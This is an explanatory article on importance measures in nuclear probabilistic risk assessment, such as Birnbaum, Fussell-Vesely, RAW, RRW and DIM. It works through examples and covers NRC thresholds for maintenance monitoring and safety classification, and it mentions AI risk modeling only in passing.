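# Ranking hazards when total risk is very small: importance measures in risk assessment

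## What does a risk model contain that can be ranked?

An importance measure is a number that expresses how much one contributor, such as a pump, a valve or an operator's mistake, matters to the total risk that a model estimates. Engineers use these measures mostly in nuclear power. A modern reactor has thousands of safety components, and nobody can inspect, test and improve all of them with equal care, so the plant's owner and the regulator want to know which failures deserve the most effort. The answer is harder to interpret when the plant is already very safe, because a component can account for most of the risk while the total risk is close to zero. Similar questions have begun to come up about catastrophic risks from AI systems, where the size of the total risk is disputed.

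The items to be ranked come from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that lists the ways an accident can happen and estimates how often each would occur. It does this by breaking an accident that has never happened into small failures that happen fairly often. For example, there are good records of pumps failing to start but almost none of reactor cores melting.

### An instructor who misses class

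The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, teaches the method to its inspectors with an everyday example. In its training manual, *Introduction to Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the accident is that the instructor misses the morning class. The initiating event, which starts the sequence and requires other things to work, is sunrise. An alarm clock or a wake-up call then has to get the instructor out of bed, a car has to cover the distance, and a lift or the stairs have to complete the trip.

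An event tree is a diagram that starts from the initiating event and branches at each of these steps, one way for success and the other for failure. The analyst draws a branch only where it changes the outcome. If the alarm clock rings, the wake-up call makes no difference, and if the car breaks down, the lift makes no difference either. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. Different sequences can leave the same classroom empty. In one, the instructor oversleeps because both the clock and the call failed, and in another, the instructor is awake but stuck in traffic. Reactor analysts care about such differences because some sequences that damage a core would release far more radioactivity than others.

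In the event tree, the alarm clock is a single box. A fault tree breaks this box down by working backwards from the failure (no alarm at sunrise) to its possible causes: the buzzer has no power, it gets no signal because someone set the clock wrongly, or it is broken. The analyst keeps tracing causes until every branch ends in something with a usable probability. These end points, called basic events, are the smallest failures or errors that have their own probabilities in the model. At a reactor, they include hardware faults, slips during testing and maintenance, and operators' mistakes.

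Together, the two kinds of tree yield the minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the accident, but would not be if any event were removed. A broken buzzer silences the clock by itself, so it is a minimal cut set for the clock. A broken buzzer plus a power cut is not minimal, because the broken buzzer alone is enough. A broken buzzer does not cause a missed class if the wake-up call still comes, so the cut set for the missed class has to contain both failures.

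This example uses invented numbers to show how to calculate the total. There are 200 teaching mornings a year. On any given morning, the probability is 0.005 that the buzzer has no power, 0.003 that the clock is wrong, 0.002 that the buzzer is broken, 0.05 that the wake-up call fails, 0.002 that the car fails, 0.01 that the lift fails and 0.001 that something blocks the stairs. Multiplying the probabilities within each cut set, and then by 200, gives the following.

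| Minimal cut set (after sunrise) | Probability per morning | Missed classes per year |
|---|---|---|
| No power at buzzer, wake-up call fails | 0.00025 | 0.05 |
| Clock set wrongly, wake-up call fails | 0.00015 | 0.03 |
| Buzzer broken, wake-up call fails | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Car fails | 0.002 | 0.4 |
| Lift fails, stairs blocked | 0.00001 | 0.002 |
| Total | 0.00251 | 0.502 |

The total, about one missed class every two years, is the base risk: the model's total risk with every basic event at its normal probability. (Simple addition slightly overstates it, because two cut sets can occur on the same morning. With probabilities this small the error is trivial.)

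The multiplication assumes that the failures are independent, and a risk model can be badly wrong if they are not. Suppose the wake-up call comes through a hotel switchboard on the same circuit as the clock. A loss of power then disables both, so it is a cut set by itself and causes one missed class a year instead of 0.05. This nearly triples the base risk and moves the power supply past the car to the top of the list. The manual describes a real case of this kind at a boiling water reactor, where silt in the service water system raised the chance that its redundant valves would all fail together. Because many other systems depended on that water, the likelihood of core damage rose significantly.

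### The total for a reactor

At a reactor, initiating events include a broken coolant pipe, the loss of grid power and an earthquake, and the trees produce thousands of accident sequences. The core damage frequency (CDF) is the sum of the frequencies of all the sequences that damage the core. It is the estimated number of such accidents per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Core damage is less severe than core melt, and it may not harm anyone outside the plant, because the containment building may hold.

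Analysts extend the model to the containment to estimate the large release frequency (LRF), which is the summed frequency of all sequences that end in a large radioactive release. The large early release frequency (LERF) counts only releases that occur before emergency measures such as evacuation can take effect. Countries define "large" differently. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report from the American regulator, the NRC, mentions that Finland and Canada set the threshold at 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137 and the United Kingdom at 200. The NRC uses LRF to review new designs and LERF to oversee operating plants, and its staff have recommended that a new plant switch to LERF no later than its first fuel load.

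A CDF of 1 in 100,000 per year is an average rate. It does not mean that the plant will run for 100,000 years and then have an accident, or that accidents arrive at regular intervals. Siu and colleagues call the average time between events this rare a theoretical concept. The rate is useful for calculating other probabilities. If nothing changes, a reactor with this CDF has roughly a 1 in 2,500 chance of core damage over forty years of operation, and a fleet of a hundred such reactors has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance each year. Siu and colleagues did this calculation for the actual American fleet and got about 0.5% per year, or 5% over ten years. They added that the assumption of an unchanging fleet was clearly untrue, given the new requirements after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

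They also say that a PRA is not a prediction, and compare it to knowing the odds on two dice. A gambler who knows that seven is the most likely total, with a probability of only one in six, has not forecast a seven. Likewise, an accident that follows an unlikely sequence does not by itself show that the model was wrong.

NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full-scale trial of these methods. Fault trees already existed, and NRC credits them to NASA and the aircraft manufacturers. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, proposed in 1972 to calculate the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures and add them up. The work took 60 people, three years and about four million dollars, and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per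 year. The risks had to be "estimated, rather than measured", because no American commercial plant had yet had an accident with a significant release. Criticism was so harsh that the Commission disavowed the executive summary. According to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history on the agency's blog, the study was rescued only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when investigators urged the agency to make more use of PRA.

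The total was perhaps the study's least interesting result for ranking. Plant designers had treated the break of a large coolant pipe as the accident to guard against. The study indicated that a small break, though less severe, could contribute more to the risk. It also drew attention to human error and to equipment such as the auxiliary feedwater system, which did not count as a safety system at the time. A ranking of accidents by apparent severity would have missed these findings.

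### Hazards, scenarios and contributors

A risk model distinguishes between hazards, scenarios and contributors, which everyday speech confuses. A hazard is a source of harm, such as a flood or the fission products in nuclear fuel, two examples from the training course of the Idaho National Laboratory, a U.S. government research centre. NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* instead uses "hazard" for the outcome to prevent, such as core damage. A scenario is a complete sequence of events, from an initiating event to the final outcome. A contributor is an element that can appear in many scenarios, such as the failed wake-up call or a pump that will not start.

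Importance measures rank contributors to risk. Analysts can also calculate some of these measures for whole sequences, cut sets and systems, which are groups of basic events. But people mostly want to rank things they can repair, test or train for. The hazard itself, the fission products, is not ranked. Ranking it would be useless because it is part of every scenario, and without it there would be no risk to apportion.

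Contributors' shares of the risk can also overlap. In the table above, the shares of the five cut sets add up to 100%. The failed wake-up call belongs to three of those cut sets, which together make up about 20% of the total, and the same 20% is also included in the shares of the clock's faults. As a result, the shares of all seven basic events add up to about 120%. We therefore can't work out how much risk would remain after fixing several contributors from their shares alone.

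A failure that analysts left out of the model has no rank, which is different from a low rank. The Reactor Safety Study gave only a cursory analysis of fire, although a serious one broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, and detailed fire models came later. A French study of around 1990 found that a reactor at low power or shut down could, under some conditions, have a CDF comparable to one at full power, which prompted American analysts to model those states at two plants. Until then, equipment that mattered mainly during a shutdown could hardly have scored well in a full-power model, however important it was. Models can also leave out detail about the failures they include. In an ordinary event tree a step either succeeds or fails, and *Development of Importance Measures Reflecting the Risk Triplet* (2025) argues that this hides differences in timing and severity that matter to someone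 trying to stop an accident partway through. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider gap for AI systems, because classical PRA assumes that people can specify the failure modes in advance.

### Shares and amounts

A relative measure gives a contributor's effect as a percentage or multiple of the base risk, while an absolute measure gives it in units of risk, such as core damage accidents per reactor-year.

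How far the two can diverge depends on how much the totals differ, and the totals vary widely between reactors. Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates for 61 American operating reactors and found CDFs from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a median of about 1 in 20,000. The round figure of 1 in 100,000 is therefore realistic for an operating plant, though somewhat below the median. Estimates for new designs ran from about 2 in a million down to 4 in 100 million, so 1 in 10 million is an ordinary figure for a new design. That is a thousand times lower than the NRC's subsidiary safety goal of 1 in 10,000.

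If a valve's failure is involved in half of a plant's base risk, its relative importance is 50%, however large or small that risk is. At a plant with a core damage frequency (CDF) of 1 in 100,000 reactor-years, that half is one accident in 200,000 reactor-years. At a plant with a CDF of 1 in 10 million, it is one in 20 million, which is a hundred times smaller in absolute terms.

All of these CDFs are model outputs, not observed rates. American light water reactors, the type in commercial use there, had one core damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years up to the time of the 2016 report. From that record alone, Siu and colleagues derive a rate of about 3 in 10,000, with a very wide margin of error. This is roughly six times the median of the PRA estimates. They think the statistical figure is too coarse for regulation because it treats all plants in all decades as the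 same, but they grant that analysts should re-examine their models if the two kinds of estimate differ greatly. Even this rough comparison can't be made for the newest designs, because a hundred reactors with a CDF of 1 in 10 million would take 100,000 years, on average, to produce one accident.

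## How do the standard importance measures work, and why do they disagree?

All the standard importance measures follow from one equation. Take any contributor that fails with probability p. Some minimal cut sets include its failure and others do not, so the total risk R has two parts:

R = a·p + b

Here b is the risk from the cut sets that do not include the contributor. The cut sets that include it add a·p, where a is the risk they would add if the contributor were certain to fail. In the example of the instructor who misses class, the wake-up call fails with probability 0.05. This failure causes a missed class only when the alarm clock also fails, which happens on about 2 of the 200 mornings in a year, so a is 2 missed classes per year and a·p is 0.1. The car and the lift account for b, which is 0.402, so the base risk, a·p + b, is 0.502.

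The risk is a + b if the contributor has certainly failed (p = 1) and b if it can never fail (p = 0). The measures are differences and ratios of a + b, R and b.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | a | Risk with the contributor failed, minus risk with it working perfectly |
| Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) | a·p / R | Fraction of base risk that comes from cut sets containing it |
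| Criticality importance | a·p / R | Fraction of base risk that would disappear if it never failed |
| Risk reduction worth (RRW) | R / b | Factor by which risk would fall if it never failed |
| Risk achievement worth (RAW) | (a + b) / R | Factor by which risk would rise if it had failed |

Birnbaum importance is the oldest of these measures. The mathematician Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed it in 1969, according to Haugen and Rausand's *Importance of Basic Events*. It is the difference between a + b and b, which is a, the slope of the line, or how much R changes per unit change in p. Contini and Matuzas (2010), in *Components' Importance Measures for Initiating and Enabling Events in Fault Tree Analysis*, describe it as the probability that the system is in a critical state, in which the system works if the component works and fails if the component fails. In a reactor model, analysts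 multiply that probability by the frequency of the initiating event, so the result is in accidents per year.

In *Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations*, Borgonovo and Smith (2025) trace FV to a 1975 paper by J. Fussell. FV can also be read as a conditional probability. Karanta defines it this way in *Importance measures for the dynamic flowgraph methodology*, as the probability that a cut set containing the contributor has occurred, given that the accident has happened.

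FV and criticality importance have the same formula in the table because the equation adds up the cut sets. They differ slightly when the analyst allows for cut sets that occur together. *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a system of three parts, A, B and C, that fails when any two of them fail. If all three fail, A's cut sets have occurred, but the system would have failed even if A had worked. FV includes this case and criticality importance leaves it out. If each part has a failure probability of 0.1, A has an FV of 68% and a criticality importance of 64%. With a probability of 0.001, both are 67%. Bäckström and colleagues recommend criticality importance, which they call fractional contribution, because it is exactly the share of risk that making the part perfectly reliable would remove. Most reactor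 equipment has a low enough failure probability that the choice makes little difference.

RRW contains the same information as FV. Since b equals R − a·p, dividing R by b gives 1/(1 − FV), so the two measures always produce the same ranking. RAW is different. The risk with the contributor failed, a + b, equals R + a(1 − p). Dividing by R, and replacing a/R with FV/p, gives

RAW = 1 + FV × (1 − p)/p

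The fraction (1 − p)/p is the odds against failure. A part that fails one time in a hundred has odds of 99 to 1 against failing, so its RAW is 1 plus 99 times its FV. If two parts have the same FV, the more reliable one therefore has the higher RAW.

Birnbaum importance is the only absolute measure in the table, but RAW and RRW can also be defined as differences. Borgonovo and Smith point out that in the 1983 report they cite for RAW, it can be either a ratio or a difference, and the same is true of RRW. As differences, RAW is a(1 − p) and RRW is a·p, both in accidents per year. A reader therefore has to check the units of an unfamiliar RAW value before comparing it with another.

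### Improving a weak part and protecting a reliable one

That report was *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), written for the NRC. Its purpose was to evaluate the importance of the containment and the safety functions, and it separated how much a better feature could reduce the risk from how much the existing feature does to keep the risk from rising. Vesely and colleagues recommended RRW for choosing improvements and RAW for choosing what to maintain and keep reliable. *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application* (Vesely and Davis, 1985) extended the idea to human actions and suggested using the two measures to set priorities for inspections and for backfitting, which means adding safety features to existing plants.

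An invented plant with five components, A to E, shows how far the importance measures can disagree. An initiating event occurs 0.01 times a year, and core damage follows if A and B both fail, if C fails, or if D and E both fail. These three sets of failures, called cut sets, contribute 5×10⁻⁶, 5×10⁻⁶ and 4×10⁻⁸ per year. The base risk is their sum, 1.004×10⁻⁵ per year, or about 1 in 100,000 per year.

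| Component | p | Birnbaum (per year) | FV | RRW | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.498 | 1.99 | 50.3 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.498 | 1.99 | 10.5 |
| C | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.498 | 1.99 | 997 |
| D | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 0.004 | 1.004 | 2.99 |
| E | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 0.004 | 1.004 | 2.99 |

A and B have the same FV because they appear only in the one cut set they share. C has the same FV because its failure happens to be as likely as A and B failing together. Halving the failure probability of any one of the three would remove about a quarter of the base risk.

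Their RAW values differ almost a hundredfold because RAW depends on what protection is left after the failure. If A has failed, core damage still requires B to fail, which has a probability of 5%. If B has failed, core damage still requires A to fail, which has a probability of 1%. If C has failed, no protection is left, so every initiating event damages the core. A RAW of about 1,000 means that one day with C out of action carries as much risk as about 1,000 ordinary days, or nearly three years, while one day with B out of action carries as much risk as about ten ordinary days.

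A manager with money for one improvement would probably look at B first. It fails one time in twenty, so it may be easy to improve, whereas C already fails only one time in 2,000. The same manager would choose C when deciding which component must never be neglected. Neither FV nor RAW includes the cost of an improvement, so the manager also needs a separate cost estimate.

Ranking components by importance is a substitute for calculating how a decision would change the risk. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the NRC's chairman, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards argued that the best basis for a decision is the calculated effect of each option on core damage frequency or on large early releases. Sometimes that effect is hard to calculate. For instance, a regulator may want stricter quality requirements for important components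 when nobody has quantified how much those requirements would change the risk. The committee called the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary".

The table leaves out the initiating event, which belongs to every cut set and so has an FV of 100%. Its RAW has no clear meaning, because the event has a frequency rather than a probability. Setting the frequency to 1 per year would multiply the risk by 100, and setting it to 1 per month would multiply it by 1,200. Contini and Matuzas add that order matters, because an accident happens only if the shutdown system has already failed when the pressure rises, not if it fails after shutting the plant down. They therefore calculate the importance of initiating events separately from that of the protective equipment.

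### Should importance depend on the component's own reliability?

Birnbaum importance does not depend on p. A's value of 0.0005 comes from the initiating event's frequency and B's failure probability, and it would be the same if A failed half the time. Haugen and Rausand say that this may be regarded as a weakness, since one would expect the importance of a failure to depend on how likely it is. They still see a use for the measure early in an analysis, when an analyst can calculate it from rough estimates and then spend most of the time finding good data for the events that score highest.

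Birnbaum also proposed a version that needs no probabilities. As Karanta explains, this structural importance is the proportion of all possible states of the other components in which the component is critical. In the five-component plant, the other four components can be in 16 states. C is critical in 9 of them, and A, B, D and E are each critical in 3. A and D therefore have equal structural importance, even though A's Birnbaum importance is 25 times D's. Karanta does not consider a measure informative if it treats all failures as equally probable. Structural importance may be the only measure available for a new design without failure data, but it describes only how the parts are connected.

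In *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, Laitonen and Niemelä of Finland's nuclear regulator disagree with Haugen and Rausand and see Birnbaum importance's independence from p as an advantage. Engineers often plot FV against RAW to see which components score highly on both. Laitonen and Niemelä object that the formula above ties the two axes together, since p and FV determine RAW whatever the system looks like. They prefer to plot p against Birnbaum importance, because p describes the component's quality and Birnbaum importance describes how much protection remains when it fails. The product of the two is a·p, the component's absolute contribution to the risk.

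They illustrate the difference with a water line that has one pump and one valve. The pump fails with probability 0.01, the valve with probability 0.0001 and the pipe with probability 0.00001, and any of these failures stops the water. The system fails with a probability of about 1%. They then add a second valve and a more reliable second pump in parallel, which reduces the system's failure probability to about 1 in 47,000. The pipe is unchanged, but its FV rises from 0.001 to 0.47 and its RAW rises from 99 to 47,400. Its Birnbaum importance remains at 1 because a broken pipe still stops the water.

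Laitonen and Niemelä next make the pipe ten times more reliable, and then the second pump. The pump's RAW rises because its denominator, the total risk, has fallen. If "high risk" meant an FV above 0.1 and a RAW above 1,000, the improvement would move the pump from the medium-risk category to the high-risk one. On their own plot, the pump moves towards lower probability.

The example makes a good case against reading a higher FV or RAW as a sign that a component has got worse, but the new ranking can still be useful. The pipe accounts for about half of the remaining risk, so there would be good reason to start there if the line were to be improved again. Laitonen and Niemelä accept that each measure contains different information and has its own use. Karanta notes that relative measures have a practical advantage, since their rankings are usually less sensitive to uncertainty.

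### Why the measures do not add up over groups

Decisions often affect several components at once, such as all the valves of one make or everything that one crew maintains. Adding up the importance of the individual components usually gives the wrong answer for the group. *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications* (Cheok, Parry and Sherry, 1998) found no simple relationship between the importance of single components and that of a group.

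FVs overlap just as the shares of the missed classes do. In the five-component plant, the FVs of A and C can be added because the two have no cut set in common, and fixing both would remove 99.6% of the risk. This doesn't work for A and B, because fixing both removes no more risk than fixing one. *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures* (Borgonovo, 2006) gives the general rule that FVs add up when any one of the failures is enough (an "or" gate in the fault tree), and that the group's FV equals that of a single member when all of them have to fail (an "and" gate).

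RAW can mislead more seriously. D and E each have a RAW of about 3, the lowest in the table. If both fail, nothing else prevents the initiating event from causing core damage, so the pair has a RAW of about 1,000, as high as C's. A plant that relaxed its maintenance of both D and E because each had a low score would have overlooked an entire line of defence. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards listed as its first limitation that a group can be significant even when none of its members are.

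By contrast, a group whose members are in series can have the same RAW as each member alone. Borgonovo and Smith analyse two parallel trains, each consisting of a pump and a valve, and all four components have a RAW of 8.84. Losing either the pump or the valve disables a train, so the RAW for losing both in the same train is still 8.84. The FVs differ, at 0.61 for a pump and 0.41 for a valve, because the pumps fail more often. A group's RAW can therefore equal that of its members or be hundreds of times higher, and the analyst has to rerun the model to find out which.

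Birnbaum importance has no natural extension to groups. It is the slope of the risk with respect to one probability, and Borgonovo notes that no such derivative exists for several probabilities at once. Adding the individual values can give absurd results. In his example, a component has three failure modes, any of which makes the system fail. Each mode has a Birnbaum importance of nearly 1, so the sum for two modes is nearly 2, which is impossible because Birnbaum importance here is the probability of a critical state.

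### When one cause disables several components

So far, D and E have failed independently. Suppose instead that 5% of each one's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, such as the wrong lubricant. This common-cause failure forms a new cut set with a probability of 0.0001. It raises the base risk by 10⁻⁶ per year, or about 10%, which is 25 times what D and E contributed before. The shared cause has an FV of 9% and a RAW of about 900, although neither D nor E looked important in the original table.

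D's own RAW is now less clear, because the risk depends on why D is out of action. If technicians have taken it out for planned maintenance, E is no more likely to fail than usual, and the RAW is 2.7. If D has failed a test and nobody knows why, there is about a 5% chance that E has the same fault, and the RAW is 48. If the analyst assumes the shared cause has occurred, E has failed as well, and the RAW is about 900.

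Many computer programs calculate RAW by setting one probability to 1 and leaving the rest of the model unchanged, which gives 2.7 in this case. Borgonovo repeats C. L. Smith's (1998) advice that an analyst who assumes a component has failed should also reconsider the chance of recovering it, the common-cause probabilities and the frequencies of initiating events. Bäckström and colleagues describe how their software replaces a component's basic event with several others, one for its independent failure and the rest for failures it shares with other components. The software calculates an importance for each event, but they leave open how to combine the results into one value for the component, since a change to a shared event also affects the other components it disables.

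### A measure that adds up

Emanuele Borgonovo and George Apostolakis proposed the differential importance measure (DIM) in 2001 to deal with groups. Suppose that every failure probability in the model changes by a small amount, written dp. The risk changes by the sum of all the terms a·dp, and a contributor's DIM is its share of that sum:

DIM of contributor i = aᵢ·dpᵢ / (a₁·dp₁ + a₂·dp₂ + … + aₙ·dpₙ)

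Because the DIMs are shares of one total, they add up to 1, and the DIM of a group is the sum of its members' DIMs. Borgonovo shows that the same holds for a component with several failure modes, so an analyst who already has the standard measures can find the importance of any group without rerunning the model.

To use the formula, the analyst must choose the size of each dp. Borgonovo considers two simple assumptions. If every probability changes by the same amount, say 0.00001, contributors rank by Birnbaum importance. If every probability changes by the same percentage, they rank by FV. The results for the five-component plant are below.

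| Component | DIM, equal amounts | DIM, equal percentages |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.70% | 33.16% |
| B | 0.94% | 33.16% |
| C | 93.98% | 33.16% |
| D | 0.19% | 0.27% |
| E | 0.19% | 0.27% |

A and B together are twice as important as C if all the inputs change by the same percentage, but C is about 17 times as important as A and B together if they change by the same amount. Both answers are valid, so the user has to know which assumption fits the decision. For example, equal percentages seem reasonable for a general decline in maintenance, because a change of 0.001 would be trivial for B but would triple C's failure probability. If the ranking includes initiating events, only equal percentages work of these two assumptions, because a frequency and a probability can't be changed by the same amount.

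Borgonovo also applies the two assumptions to twenty basic events from a published nuclear risk model. The event that ranks first under equal percentages falls to seventh under equal amounts, and the one in fifteenth place rises to first. The correlation between the two rankings, calculated with the most weight on the top ranks, is −0.32, so they tend to run in opposite directions. He had to make up the failure probabilities because the original publication did not include them, so the results illustrate the method but are not evidence about a real plant. He then splits the events into odd-numbered and even-numbered groups. Under equal amounts, which group is more important depends on whether the model was solved with the usual approximations or a more exact algorithm.

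Because DIM is additive, it describes only small changes. D and E have a combined DIM of about 0.4% or 0.5%, although losing both would multiply the risk by about 1,000. The formula leaves out this interaction because it adds the effect of changing D alone to that of changing E alone. DIM is therefore suitable for assessing a programme that makes many components slightly better or worse, but not for judging what happens when several are out of service. Like FV and RAW, it is a relative measure.

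### Measuring order and severity

Simulations that follow an accident over time capture the timing and severity that an ordinary event tree leaves out. Recent work uses these simulations to change what importance measures count.

Borgonovo and Smith simulate their two-train system 50,000 times and record when each component fails. In one run, a valve in one train fails at 2.76 hours, and the pump in the other train triggers the system's failure when it fails at 5.43 hours. A component's Barlow-Proschan importance, a measure from 1975 that depends on the order of events, is the probability that its failure triggers the system's failure. It is about 0.3 for each pump and 0.2 for each valve. These values add up to 1 because exactly one component triggers each system failure.

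Borgonovo and Smith also estimate Birnbaum importance, RAW and FV from the same 50,000 runs, whereas the usual method would require a new simulation for each component. The largest error was about 10%, and it fell to about 3% with 500,000 runs. But their system fails in 1.3% of runs, so 50,000 runs include more than 600 failures. If the failure probability were 1 in 100,000, as for a year at a typical reactor, the same number of runs would include an average of 0.5 failures. They acknowledge that the simulation is computationally demanding when components are reliable.

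Severity is the subject of Kim and Lee (2026), in *Development of a Burden Importance Measure for Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assessment*. Two accidents can both end without core damage, one with plenty of water over the fuel and the other with hardly any to spare, and an ordinary RAW treats them as equal. Kim and Lee give each simulated scenario a "burden" that depends on the lowest water level in the core. They assume that core damage begins when the level falls to 20%, and the formula is

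burden = exp[w × (20% − lowest level) / 20%]

The weight w is 1 if the level stays above 20% and 5 otherwise. A scenario that just reaches 20% has a burden of 1. One that gets down to 25% has a burden of 0.78, one that stays at 90% or above has at most 0.03, and one that empties the core has 148. The sum of each scenario's burden times its probability replaces core damage frequency. RAW is then this sum with a component failed, divided by the normal sum.

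Kim and Lee tested this on a simulated coolant leak with two safety systems available. Failure of the high-pressure injection pump multiplied the total burden by 459, while failure of the signal that starts it, which they modelled as a delay, multiplied the burden by 9.78. The difference makes sense because water can still reach the core after a late signal but not through a broken pump. An ordinary RAW might well have ranked the two in the same order.

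The new measure gives more information about near misses than ordinary RAW, but unlike ordinary RAW it requires weights, which Kim and Lee leave the analyst to set. Reducing the weight from 5 to 2 would make an empty core count about 7 times as much as one at the 20% limit, instead of 148 times. Kim and Lee have not yet tested how sensitive the ranking is to the weights, or compared it with the rankings from ordinary RAW, FV and Birnbaum importance.

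## What thresholds decide that a contributor matters?

American reactor operators use cut-offs to decide how far down a ranking the extra care should go. Traditionally, a component is significant if its FV is above 0.005 (half a percent of the base risk) or its RAW is above 2 (a doubling of the base risk). An FV of 0.005 corresponds to an RRW of about 1.005, so an operator can use RRW instead of FV.

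The NRC uses such cut-offs to define "significant" in Regulatory Guide 1.200, its guidance on whether a PRA is good enough to support a regulatory decision. According to *Risk Significance Determination* (2016), a report by the reactor designer NuScale Power, the values are based on the collective results of PRAs for operating reactors from the 1990s onwards.

In the five-component plant, A, B and C are far above both thresholds. D and E have an FV of only 0.004, so the FV test alone would miss this line of defence, but their RAW of 2.99 is enough to make them significant.

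### Deciding what to monitor

NRC's maintenance rule, 10 CFR 50.65, requires operators to set goals for their equipment and monitor it against them, to give "reasonable assurance" that the equipment can do its job. Operators follow an industry guideline, NUMARC 93-01. Laitonen and Niemelä report that it uses RRW, RAW and the cut sets that make up the top 90% of CDF to identify risk-significant equipment.

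To apply the 90% test, an analyst lists the cut sets from most to least frequent and stops when their frequencies add up to 90% of CDF. In the five-component plant, the two cut sets that contain A, B and C make up 99.6% of CDF, so D and E are left out. Their RRW of 1.004 also falls just below a threshold of 1.005, so only RAW would include them.

The operator monitors equipment on the list more closely, using specific performance criteria such as a maximum number of failures or hours out of service. It can judge low-ranked equipment that runs all the time by plant-level results such as unplanned shutdowns. Equipment that meets its criteria stays in the ordinary preventive maintenance programme. If equipment falls short, the operator has to set goals for it and correct the problem.

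The rule took effect in July 1996, and a 1999 amendment also requires operators to assess and manage the risk of maintenance work itself. NRC endorsed Revision 4A of NUMARC 93-01 in an earlier version of its guide to the rule, and endorses Revision 4F in its draft of the guide's fourth revision. The rule is still in use, and in April NRC (2026) issued guidance on how to assess operators who handle maintenance risk badly.

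### Deciding what needs special treatment

The stakes are higher in the second programme, because an operator can use it to relax requirements. American regulations define equipment as safety-related if the plant needs it to withstand a fixed list of accidents. This equipment needs special treatment, which includes testing, documentation and quality assurance beyond what industry applies to commercial-grade parts. PRAs later indicated that some safety-related equipment hardly affects the risk, while some other equipment affects it considerably.

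NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) introduced 10 CFR 50.69, a voluntary alternative rule that divides both safety-related and nonsafety-related equipment by its safety significance.

| | Safety-related | Not safety-related |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-significant | RISC-1 | RISC-2 |
| Low safety significance | RISC-3 | RISC-4 |

RISC stands for risk-informed safety classification. A RISC-1 component keeps its special treatment, and a RISC-3 component moves to lighter requirements. An operator can choose which systems to categorise, but must categorise each chosen system in full, to account for everything a component does in that system.

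Operators can follow the Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), also known as NEI 00-04, from the industry's trade association. NRC accepts this method in its Regulatory Guide 1.201, and operators were still using it in 2025. It applies three cut-offs, and exceeding any one of them makes a component a candidate for the significant class:

- The FVs of all the component's basic events, including common-cause failures, add up to more than 0.005.
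- The highest RAW of the component's own basic events is above 2.
- The highest RAW of the common-cause events that include it is above 20.

The last cut-off is higher because a common-cause event disables two or more trains at once, so its RAW is naturally larger than that of a single failure.

The Nuclear Energy Institute works through the case of valve A, which shares possible common causes of failure with valves B and C.

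| Basic event | FV | RAW | Common-cause RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails to open | 0.002 | 1.7 | – |
| A fails to remain closed | 0.00002 | 1.1 | – |
| A closed for maintenance | 0.0035 | 1.7 | – |
| A, B and C all fail to open | 0.004 | – | 54 |
| A and B fail to open | 0.0007 | – | 5.6 |
| A and C fail to open | 0.0006 | – | 4.9 |
| Value compared with the cut-off | 0.01082 (sum) | 1.7 (highest) | 54 (highest) |

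Valve A's own RAW is below the cut-off, but the valve exceeds the other two cut-offs. No single event has an FV above 0.005, so the valve would have fallen below the FV cut-off if the analyst had looked at the events separately. Adding the events' FVs prevents a component from looking unimportant merely because the model splits its failures into many events. The common-cause result also makes B and C candidates, whatever their own scores.

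To save computing time, the software discards cut sets below a chosen frequency, so a component that occurs mainly in discarded cut sets can get a RAW that is too low. The Nuclear Energy Institute recommends a cutoff at least 100,000 times below the base CDF, which means 10⁻¹⁰ per year or lower for a plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁵ per year. Analysts still have to check that the cutoff has not removed anything with a RAW above 2.

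If a component stays below all three thresholds, the analyst runs sensitivity studies. The analyst raises all the human error probabilities to the 95th percentile of their uncertainty ranges, then lowers them to the 5th, does the same for common-cause failures, and finally assumes that no equipment is out for maintenance. Lowering the probabilities can reveal hidden risks because FV and RAW are relative, and a pessimistic estimate for one contributor lowers the scores of the others.

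For example, a valve might have an FV of 0.003, a RAW of 1.4 and a common-cause RAW of 8. If lowering the human error probabilities halves the base risk, and none of those errors occur in the valve's cut sets, the valve's absolute contribution stays the same but its FV doubles to 0.006, which is above the threshold. Its RAW values rise to 1.8 and 15, which are still below their thresholds. The analyst would report this result to the expert panel, which would decide whether it matters.

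The analyst repeats the process for LERF and for other sources of risk: fires, earthquakes, other external hazards and shutdown. The analyst assesses these sources separately because their models often rely on more pessimistic assumptions, and combining them could hide what matters in the ordinary model. The analyst then averages a component's importance across the hazards, weighting each by its share of total CDF. Suppose a component has an FV of 0.03 for earthquakes, which have a CDF of 10⁻⁶, and an FV of 0.001 for internal events, which have a CDF of 10⁻⁵. Its average FV is about 0.0036, so the panel may class it as low despite its importance in an earthquake. If a plant has only a simpler seismic analysis without accident frequencies, all the equipment on the analysed paths to a safe shutdown counts as significant.

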